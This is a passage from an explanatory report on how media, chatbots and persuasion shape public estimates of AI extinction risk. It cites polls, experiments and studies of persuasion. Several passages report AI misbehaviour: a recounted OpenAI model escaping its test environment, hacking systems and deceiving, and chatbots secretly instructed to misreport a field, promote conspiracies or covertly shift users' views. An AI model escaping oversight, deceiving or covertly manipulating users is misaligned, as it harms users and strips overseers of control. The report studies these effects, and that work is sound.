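| 0.38% and 3% (tournament, extinction by 2100) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% and 20% (adversarial collaboration) | 10.1% | 1.7% |

For the adversarial collaboration, choosing the arithmetic rather than the geometric mean changes the answer sixfold. The participants had different views of the world and kept them after eight weeks of argument, so their estimates look much more like rival hypotheses than noisy readings of one quantity. That favours the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't justify equal weights. In the first example, a reader who thinks the sceptics are four times as likely to be right should calculate 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, which gives 4.8%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds. Anyone who picks the geometric mean because its answer seems more reasonable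 may just trust the sceptics more, and it would be clearer to say so.

A wide split should make the reader less confident in her estimate, however she arrives at it. Suppose she starts at 10.5% and hears about an upcoming safety test. The worried experts put the chance of failure at 50%, and the sceptics put it at 10%. If the test fails, she should think the worried experts are more likely to be right than she did before, and raise her estimate to about 17%. If it passes, she should lower her estimate to about 8%. If all 100 experts had said 10.5% and made the same prediction about the test, the result would have given her no reason to trust some of them more than others.

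Disagreement among experts can make a reader less confident without reducing her estimate of the risk to zero, though people often treat it as a reason to forget about the risk. If sceptics put the risk at 1% and more worried experts put it at 20%, a reader who is 95% sure the sceptics are right would estimate it at 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%, which is twice the sceptics' estimate.

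## How news, social media and chatbots change what experts said

Most readers see only the part of expert opinion on AI risk that reaches them through their media diet, the mix of outlets, feeds, people and chatbots they get information from. A media diet can change a reader's beliefs through selection (which experts she hears), framing (how a story presents what they said) and repetition (how often she sees a claim, and so how easily she recalls it). For example, someone who hears about AI several times a week, always from chief executives in cheerful stories about new products, may have a badly skewed idea of what experts think even if nothing she read was false.

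It helps to distinguish these effects because they have different remedies. Hearing from more experts would correct for selection, reading the original statement would correct for framing, and tracing ten stories back to one post would correct for repetition.

### Where people hear about AI

Most Americans come across AI in passing. Pew Research Center (2025) looked at a month of people's web browsing and found that 49% visited at least one page mainly about AI, typically only a handful of times. Chatbot websites counted, so the share who read an article about AI was probably lower. Only one in ten searched for anything related to AI.

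Pew Research Center's *Americans' main sources of information on various topics are diverse*, a survey from March 2026, covered eleven topics, of which federal regulation of technology and media companies was the closest to AI risk. The news media were the main source of information on that topic for 44% of adults, social media for 19%, and friends, family or acquaintances for 4%, while 17% got no information about it. The shares for social media and for no information were the highest of any topic.

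Social media and video networks have overtaken both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. On a feed, software chooses much of what people see next, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. It may therefore show an alarming resignation post to more people than a careful reply to it.

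### Which experts people hear

The event that prompts a story often determines whom the journalist quotes. When a company launches a product, for example, it also supplies someone to talk about it. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 analysis which found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in the analysis came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Tech Policy Press found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from early 2024 worked in commercial technology.

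A few executives get most of the media attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Amodei 4%. Carma also found that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators on AI, though they were among the sources audiences trusted least. Audiences trusted academics most.

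Coverage with a high share of industry sources isn't necessarily complacent, since Hubinger and Coxon would both have counted as industry sources. Whether the person quoted has a stake in the particular product seems to matter more. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022.

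| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The quotes can't explain the whole difference, because a story's subject affects both its sources and its tone. A story about a product launch will usually quote the maker, while a story about a wrongful arrest may not. Journalists also added their own criticism, which is why a fifth of the articles that cited only invested people were still mainly negative. These articles appeared before ChatGPT, and only five mentioned mass job losses and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, so they are a poor guide to how newspapers cover extinction now.

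Readers of left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also learn about different risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms in articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Malicious use appeared in 43% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36% from left-leaning ones, while social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 26% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 37% from left-leaning ones. When covering AI safety and failures, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak guardrails, and right-leaning outlets about loss of control and extinction.

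By September 2026, YouGov's polls showed that liberals were more worried than conservatives about extinction, the opposite of what the news coverage might have led one to expect. The outlets may have changed what they covered after 2024, and Allaham and colleagues could collect only articles that were free to read. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to infer what an audience believes from what its newspapers print.

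### The same risk in a different frame

Framing, in the strictest sense, means changing the wording without changing the information. For example, "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" and "a 90% chance that it doesn't" are the same estimate. Researchers who study AI news usually use the term more loosely, to mean the aspects of a subject that a story stresses.

North American news stresses caution more than news elsewhere does, but this seems to have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models identify the lesson of each article in a collection published from 2022 to September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But the North American outlets were slightly more negative about other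 subjects, with 41% of their comparison articles, which were not mainly about AI, being negative.

Piper and Pearman found that North American articles on AI were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than articles from other regions. The gap shrank to five points when they adjusted for how negative each article was. This may overcorrect, because warnings are negative almost by definition. Even so, an American who finds AI news gloomy could check whether other news seems gloomy to her too.

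Business coverage can be much more positive. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and classed 47% as positive and 32% as neutral. A manager who reads mostly business news could therefore form a different impression of AI from a voter who reads mostly political news, even if they agree on the facts.

Researchers have to assign frames at random to find out whether they change opinions. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in a nationally representative survey. People who read a text framing AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one framing it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans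 positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

These experiments show that a text's emphasis can change what people say about AI policy. That change may be reasonable, because a text that stresses AI's benefits may tell readers about benefits they hadn't known of. Neither experiment tested a warning about extinction, a subject that many people have heard less about and may feel more strongly about.

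### How repetition works

People judge how likely or common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Repetition makes a claim easier to recall even if it adds no evidence. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) found that people who heard one member of a group repeat an opinion thought more of the group shared it, even when they knew that all the statements came from the same person.

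The result suggests that repetition could distort readers' sense of how much experts agree about AI risk. A reader who sees Hubinger's estimate in a news alert, a podcast clip and three friends' posts may know that it is one man's figure and still come away feeling that "experts" say 10%. In the same way, a few executives who give many interviews could make reassurance seem more widely shared than it is.

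Some polls come close to measuring recall. In the Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted question about causes of extinction, for example, the share of people who name AI partly reflects how readily it comes to mind. News coverage could raise that share without making anyone think extinction more likely.

### Why one article differs from a diet

In an experiment, people usually see one message and answer questions about it within minutes. In ordinary life, they read many messages, some of them conflicting, and forget part of each. Suppose an article raises a reader's estimate of a risk by two percentage points, and half of the remaining effect fades each week. If she reads one such article a week, her estimate will eventually rise by 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or four points. If only a tenth fades each week, it will rise by 20 points. Measuring only the first two-point rise can't distinguish these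 cases, and a reassuring article every week could cancel the effect in both.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020 (*The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes*, 2022). The viewers changed some of their beliefs and attitudes, but most then returned to their old viewing habits and the effects largely faded. This suggests that news sources influence people mainly while they keep using them. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on news about AI.

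Without random assignment, it is very hard to tell how a media diet affects people's beliefs. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that people who used chatbots at least weekly were less worried about the risks of chatbots. Their odds of being worried were about a third (0.35) of other people's, after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics. Given how many people in the sample were worried overall, this would mean that about 63% of regular users were worried, compared with 83% of everyone else.

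Using chatbots may have reassured people. But worried people may also avoid chatbots, and people with jobs in technology may both use them more and worry less, for reasons unrelated to that use. Fear may likewise lead people to read the news about AI, since a person who already fears AI is more likely to click on a story about extinction. The survey also asked about the risks of chatbots, and someone who thinks ChatGPT is harmless can still think superintelligence would be deadly.

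The correlation between media use and opinion may be weaker for AI than for more politicised subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans' media use predicted their views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. Perhaps different media audiences had not yet formed settled views on AI. That may have changed since September 2026, when extinction became front-page news.

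### What 10% means outside a laboratory

A probability can take on a different meaning even when every outlet copies it correctly. Axios compares Hubinger's 10% to a warning from Boeing's head of safety about the next generation of aircraft. Passengers would interpret such a warning as a failure rate, the kind of number engineers get by counting crashes, whereas Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief about something that has never happened.

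The alarmed passenger in this comparison is more reasonable than she may seem. Suppose one aircraft is known to crash on 10% of flights. Experts disagree about another, and a passenger thinks its true crash rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Her chance of dying on her next flight is 10% in either aircraft, so the experts' uncertainty is no reason to board the second one.

The uncertainty does affect how much she can learn by waiting. Ten safe flights would not change her estimate for the first aircraft, but for the second they would make the lower rate much more likely and bring her estimate down to about 3%. So a person who hears an AI researcher's 10% as a measured rate gets the size of the risk right but will expect the number to stay the same, and may think the researcher dishonest when it changes. She may also miss that Hubinger, like the man from Boeing in the example, was talking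 about a later generation of the technology.

People can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Only in New York did most people choose that answer. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the answer that it would rain 30% of the time tomorrow. Someone could similarly take "a 10% risk of human extinction" to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, rather than that it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

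Replacing the number with words doesn't solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, assigns fixed ranges to its verbal terms. For example, "very unlikely" means below 10%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested such terms in 24 countries. Laypeople in every country read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

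A journalist who considers "5%" too precise and writes that researchers think extinction from AI is "very unlikely" could leave readers with a *higher* estimate than if the article had given the number. Writing "very unlikely (about 5%)" would be safer.

Experts might hesitate to say how unsure they are, for fear that people will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

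That is encouraging for a researcher who wants to say "10%, but I could easily be persuaded of 3% or 30%". But the experiments used subjects such as unemployment and immigration, for which statisticians have data and the range is usually small compared with the figure. A tenfold range might reduce trust more. It would also be honest, and readers who trust an expert less after learning how unsure he is may have trusted him too much before.

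### Chatbots as relays of expert opinion

How many people use chatbots as a secondhand source depends on whether pollsters ask about "news" or "information". Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll which found that 57% of American adults never get news from AI. Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Press Gazette adds that the figure is 16% among people under 35, and that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that people use chatbots far more often to look for information than to get news.

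| What people do | Where and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | US, May 2026 | 7% | Semafor |
| Use a chatbot for news weekly | 48 markets, 2026 | 10% | The Decoder |
| Use AI to look for information weekly | Six markets, 2025 | 24% | Simon and colleagues |
| Saw a search page with an AI summary in one month | US, 2025 | About 60% | Pew Research Center |

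Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI could wipe out humanity would probably say she was looking for information rather than news, so the news figures wouldn't include her. People may also read an AI summary when they type the same question into a search engine, without having chosen to consult a chatbot.

In Enock and Margetts' British survey, between 63% and 71% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on climate change, elections, health, law and public services. They trusted experts and online search more, and newspapers, television and social media less. The respondents came from a website where people sign up to take surveys, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another British survey in 2026. The general public may well trust chatbots less. The survey did not cover trust in chatbots on the risks of AI.

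Whether chatbots deserve this trust depends on the subject. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, had two physicists mark ChatGPT's answers to questions about gravitational waves and a constant of atomic physics. The standard version mostly scored between 7 and 9 out of 10. Collins and colleagues explain that most online text about physics reflects mainstream physics, so a model trained on it will usually repeat the mainstream view. AI risk has no mainstream view, so a chatbot has to describe a split among experts, and it may blur that split or pick a side.

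Someone can also easily make a chatbot misreport a field. Collins and colleagues gave another version ten fringe papers on each subject and told it to treat them as authoritative and not reveal where they came from. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and mostly scored between 0 and 2. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the model needed no retraining. A campaign group or a company could do the same for either side of the argument about AI, and users would not see the instructions.

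Chatbots may also accept a false premise in a prompt. When the researchers asked several models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun, only one or two noticed that no neutron star can be that heavy. A user who asks "Why do most experts expect AI to kill us?" could likewise get a fluent explanation of a view most experts don't hold.

Summaries can also lose qualifications, which is a subtler fault and perhaps a worse one for AI risk. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate. Newer models may do better, but an estimate of extinction risk depends so heavily on its outcome, date and conditions that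 a summary can mislead by leaving out any of them. The language models that Kauk questioned had a similar fault. Their answers varied far less than researchers' did, so a person who asks a model for a number gets a reasonable-looking middle estimate without learning how widely experts disagree.

A chatbot can also make its own forecasts rather than relay other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve fairly soon. The best system searches for recent evidence, breaks each question into parts and combines several forecasts, so its record doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's first answer is reliable. It also doesn't show that anyone's estimate of extinction risk is reliable, for the same reasons that a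 human forecaster's record doesn't.

### Asking a product about its own dangers

A company that makes a chatbot has a stake in what the chatbot tells people about the risks of AI. It could train the chatbot to reassure customers, repeat the company's own warnings, or praise its safety work over a rival's. These biases could also arise without a deliberate decision, because the employees who write guidelines for "balanced" answers will have their own idea of what balance is.

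Kauk's results are some evidence against large differences in bias between companies' models, because models that each served their maker's particular interests should have disagreed more about the risk. But the results can't rule out a bias that all the companies share. A human expert with such a conflict of interest might at least have a record of resigning or publicly arguing with an employer. A chatbot has no career to risk, so whether it gives a warning provides none of the evidence that Coxon's resignation did.

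The user's own opinions are a second source of bias. The Decoder reports concern that chatbots could reinforce what people already believe. This would be particularly hard to notice with AI risk, because people who are worried about it and people who aren't can both cite a Turing Award winner.

### A wider diet, or the same one for everybody

A chatbot could be a real improvement for people with a narrow media diet, and those who would otherwise hear nothing have the most to gain. Someone who has only seen Hubinger's number in her feed can ask what he meant, what sceptics say, what the surveys found and how they worded their questions. She can keep asking, for free and without embarrassment, until she understands. Few newspapers would print all of that, and few people have a friend who knows it. The Decoder lists wider perspectives and easier access to complex topics among the benefits.

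The worry is about what happens when everybody does this. If people's errors are independent, they mostly cancel out in the average. If people share a source, they share its errors. Suppose each person's estimate is typically off by *s*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average of *n* people is then:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If 1,000 people's estimates are each off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is off by about 0.3 points. If they all consult similar chatbots, each person's error might fall to 6 points while the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5. The average would then be off by about 4.2 points, even though each person is more accurate, and adding more people would hardly reduce that error.

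That comparison overstates how accurate the average was before chatbots, because people's errors were never independent. They watched the same films and read the same wire stories. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the average would have been off by about 5.5 points, and the chatbots would have improved it. Whether chatbots make the average more accurate therefore depends on how much people's sources overlap today, which nobody has measured for AI risk.

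The case that chatbots help individuals currently looks stronger than the case that they harm the public, at least in the United States, where very few people rely on them for news. The balance will shift toward harm if more people read only the chatbot's answer. According to The Decoder, only 4% of those who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original sources, so most would not find out if a summary had changed "lose control" to "die", or presented one researcher's guess as the view of a profession.

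## What shifts opinion about AI risk

A message can change people's beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. This is easy to see when questions have known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz that included trivia and forecasting questions. Some people worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a person or with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest.

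| Who tried to persuade them | Correct when pushed towards the right answer | Correct when pushed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A person paid to succeed | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for both correct and incorrect answers, so whether it helped or harmed people depended on which answer the researchers had assigned to it. If the researchers had recorded only how often people ended up agreeing with Claude, they would have counted persuading people of wrong answers as a success.

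The main studies of messages about AI risk recorded changes in people's estimates, or which message people said would make them act. Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against a known answer, and these studies did not use a substitute, such as short-range forecasts, to test accuracy.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which he and Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and took audience questions for another 13. The audience answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

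The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the evening's effect. People chose from seven ranges, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle response moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

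The table groups the results by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Already heard or read | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

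We would expect this pattern if people were learning, since those who already knew the arguments should have taken them into account. But newcomers would also be the easiest to persuade if the arguments were bad, because they would know fewer counterarguments. The poll also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone whose mind had just changed might well have decided that she used to know only "a little", which would produce some of the pattern by itself.

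None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Two people are too few to show that experts found the case weak. If experts were as likely to move up as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher answer because they had just spent an hour in a room with the speaker, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. A comparison group could have answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, or a talk by someone who thinks the fears are overblown. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched sample exaggerates the effect. The audience was also self-selected, and Soares was the speaker and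 a co-author of the paper.

### What the rise in confidence means

Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80, among people who had heard only a little before. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares treat this as further evidence of "belief updating", because people had become surer of their new views rather than more confused.

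The estimates already show that attendees updated, if "updating" only means that their beliefs changed. A rise in confidence is very weak evidence that they updated in the stronger sense of responding correctly to what they heard, because a fluent speaker with a bad argument could also cause it. Confidence also rose among attendees who did not change their estimates.

Responding correctly to evidence can make a person less sure which experts to believe. Suppose sceptics put the risk at 1% and worried experts put it at 20%, and a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and a 10% chance that the worried experts are. She then hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the worried experts are right. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the sceptics should fall from 90% to 50%, and her own estimate of the risk should rise from 2.9% to 10.5%.

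Newcomers had just heard one side's best case and some objections, so many could reasonably have left with a higher estimate of the risk and less confidence in that estimate. To test whether they had learned anything, the organisers could have asked them to state the best objection to Soares's argument, then asked again a month later.

### One argument at a time

AI Impacts ran four small online polls with a simpler design. Each participant gave a p(doom), read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again. The eleven arguments included a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and says that nobody checked the analysis carefully.

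In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and everyone who changed their answer was equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Some of the movement was surely noise. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

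Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. They may have meant that AI will contribute to music, a reasonable view that is unrelated to extinction. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Ratings of how compelling a message is are therefore a poor guide to whether it changes people's minds about the risk.

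The first poll had listed counterarguments under each argument, as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* does. For example, one argument there is that AI will intensify competition until everyone is worse off, and the counterargument is that AI's effect on most competitive situations is unclear. With the counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. This result was more lopsided than the main poll's, though it comes from just 40 people. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might reverse the direction again. If so, the estimates would depend largely on which side people heard from last. At Harvard, where Soares could answer Kestin's objections, the audience's estimates rose.

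The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants read that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. The median participant had started at 11%, so, as the same commenter noticed, most people were learning that experts were *less* worried than they were. Someone who lowered an estimate of 25% after reading this was using the evidence sensibly. If the researchers' 5% is a good guide, this argument may have improved accuracy more than any other in the experiment.

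This also makes it a poor test of whether people listen to experts. An argument that quoted Hinton's 10–20% might have had the opposite effect on anyone whose initial estimate was 5%. Arguments about people misusing powerful tools or losing control of ordinary human processes raised estimates most, followed by arguments about AI as a rival species or agent.

### Messages meant to make people act

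Campaigners often care more about getting signatures and phone calls than about changing people's estimates of AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

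Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall. According to the abstract, they came last "across all demographics", but in the results section they rank fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose between messages, which is useful for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. But it measures only how messages compare with one another, so it can't show whether any of the six themes would lead people to protest or sign a petition. People also reported what they thought would move them, and in focus groups those who cared about jobs rarely connected the subject with political action. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the whole theme's ranking, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

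The study's stated aim was mobilisation. It proposes that campaigns start with harms people already care about, then turn the resulting "policy demand" into rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. The test didn't measure how likely participants thought extinction was, so it can't show that extinction messages fail to change beliefs.

Campaign methods that mobilise people can also make their beliefs less accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues expect vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot, to work through the availability heuristic, and consider them useful for raising the political importance of AI "regardless of how common they may be". Even when campaigners report real deaths truthfully, an audience that hears about them without figures will probably overestimate how often they happen.

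In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and the firm says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

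This story gave people evidence they could use, unlike the extinction messages in the earlier test. A model is more likely to escape a test environment if models are hard to control, so participants who became more worried may have been right to. But the script didn't include how many similar tests had gone well, so they couldn't know how much more worried to be. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no figures for the effect.

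### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots can now change political opinions more than most written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and at least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

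The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's morals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the model's claims inaccurate.

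The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. If so, a slower and more honest chatbot might persuade nearly as well, but listeners who can't check the claims couldn't tell which kind they were talking to.

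A chatbot can mislead people even when it says only true things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. When the researchers told an ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so this instruction favoured accurate beliefs overall. But the model could still make some people believe false theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone could mislead people about AI risk in the same way, in either direction, by listing only the incidents or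 only the safety tests that models passed.

People who talk to a chatbot about human extinction won't find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people advice on reasoning questions from assistants that were either always right or always wrong. When people saw the correct answer after each question, the assistant that was always right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference.

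People may not argue much with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that the models moved people's views about five points further than the humans did, but he sees no evidence of such effects outside experiments. The best test so far supports his doubts. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. With some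 of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A single conversation of open persuasion moved support by 21 points, but eight weeks of secret persuasion moved it by only about one percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero.

The secret version failed largely because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. A company that secretly tried to change its customers' views on AI risk would have the same difficulty. But someone who asks a chatbot whether AI will kill everyone has already raised the subject, so the open conversation is probably the better guide to how far the chatbot could change her view if it tried. None of these experiments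 tested beliefs about extinction.

### When persuasion would be an improvement

Campaigners can reply that people are too complacent about AI risk, so any honest message that worries them more also makes their beliefs more accurate. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* similarly argues that people who worry about advanced AI should be ready for the next public scare, which it calls an opportunity, but warns them not to become fear-mongers. This reasoning is sound within limits. If the risk is 30% and the public thinks it is 3%, a message that raises that estimate to 10% has helped people, even if they can't explain why they changed their minds.

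Anyone using this defence has to know roughly what the right figure is, meaning the probability that someone who had weighed all the available evidence well would give. If a message raises a group's average estimate from *a* to *b*, the average gets closer to the right figure only if that figure is above (*a* + *b*)/2. That threshold is roughly 25% for the AI Impacts participants and 53.7% for the Harvard audience, assuming in the Harvard case that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Some specialists do give estimates that high, but the median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%. Field notes that individual experts' estimates range from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Someone who agrees with LeCun could use the same defence for a campaign to calm people down.

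One also has to know what people believe now, and their answers depend on how pollsters ask. The AI Impacts participants gave lower estimates when they answered with buttons than with a slider or text box. Their average estimate was 24%, more than twice the median, so some people could be far too calm while others are far too worried. Suppose the right figure is 20%, and one reader says 2% while another says 60%. A message that raises both estimates by ten points brings the first reader ten points closer to the right figure and takes the second ten points further away, so their average error stays at 29 points.

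In Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. If learning about the subject makes people more worried, an uninformed public may well underrate the risk. But worry may also lead people to study the subject, and at Harvard the self-described experts started with estimates much like everyone else's.

A different defence is that overestimating a danger this large is safer than underestimating it. That is a good argument for taking precautions against a 5% risk, just as people insure their houses without thinking a fire is likely, but it isn't a reason to believe the risk is 20%.

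The defence is most convincing when it concerns attention instead of probability. Most voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely did not put AI among their top two issues. A campaigner could reasonably say that these voters give too little weight to something they already believe, and try to change their priorities without changing their estimates. She would still be judging what matters most, and voters could reject her judgement, but she wouldn't need to know the true risk.

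*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A campaigner can persuade without manipulating and still not know whether her audience's beliefs will become more accurate. If she also claims to be correcting their estimates of AI risk, she should be able to name the estimate above which she would tell them to worry less.

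## What improves calibration

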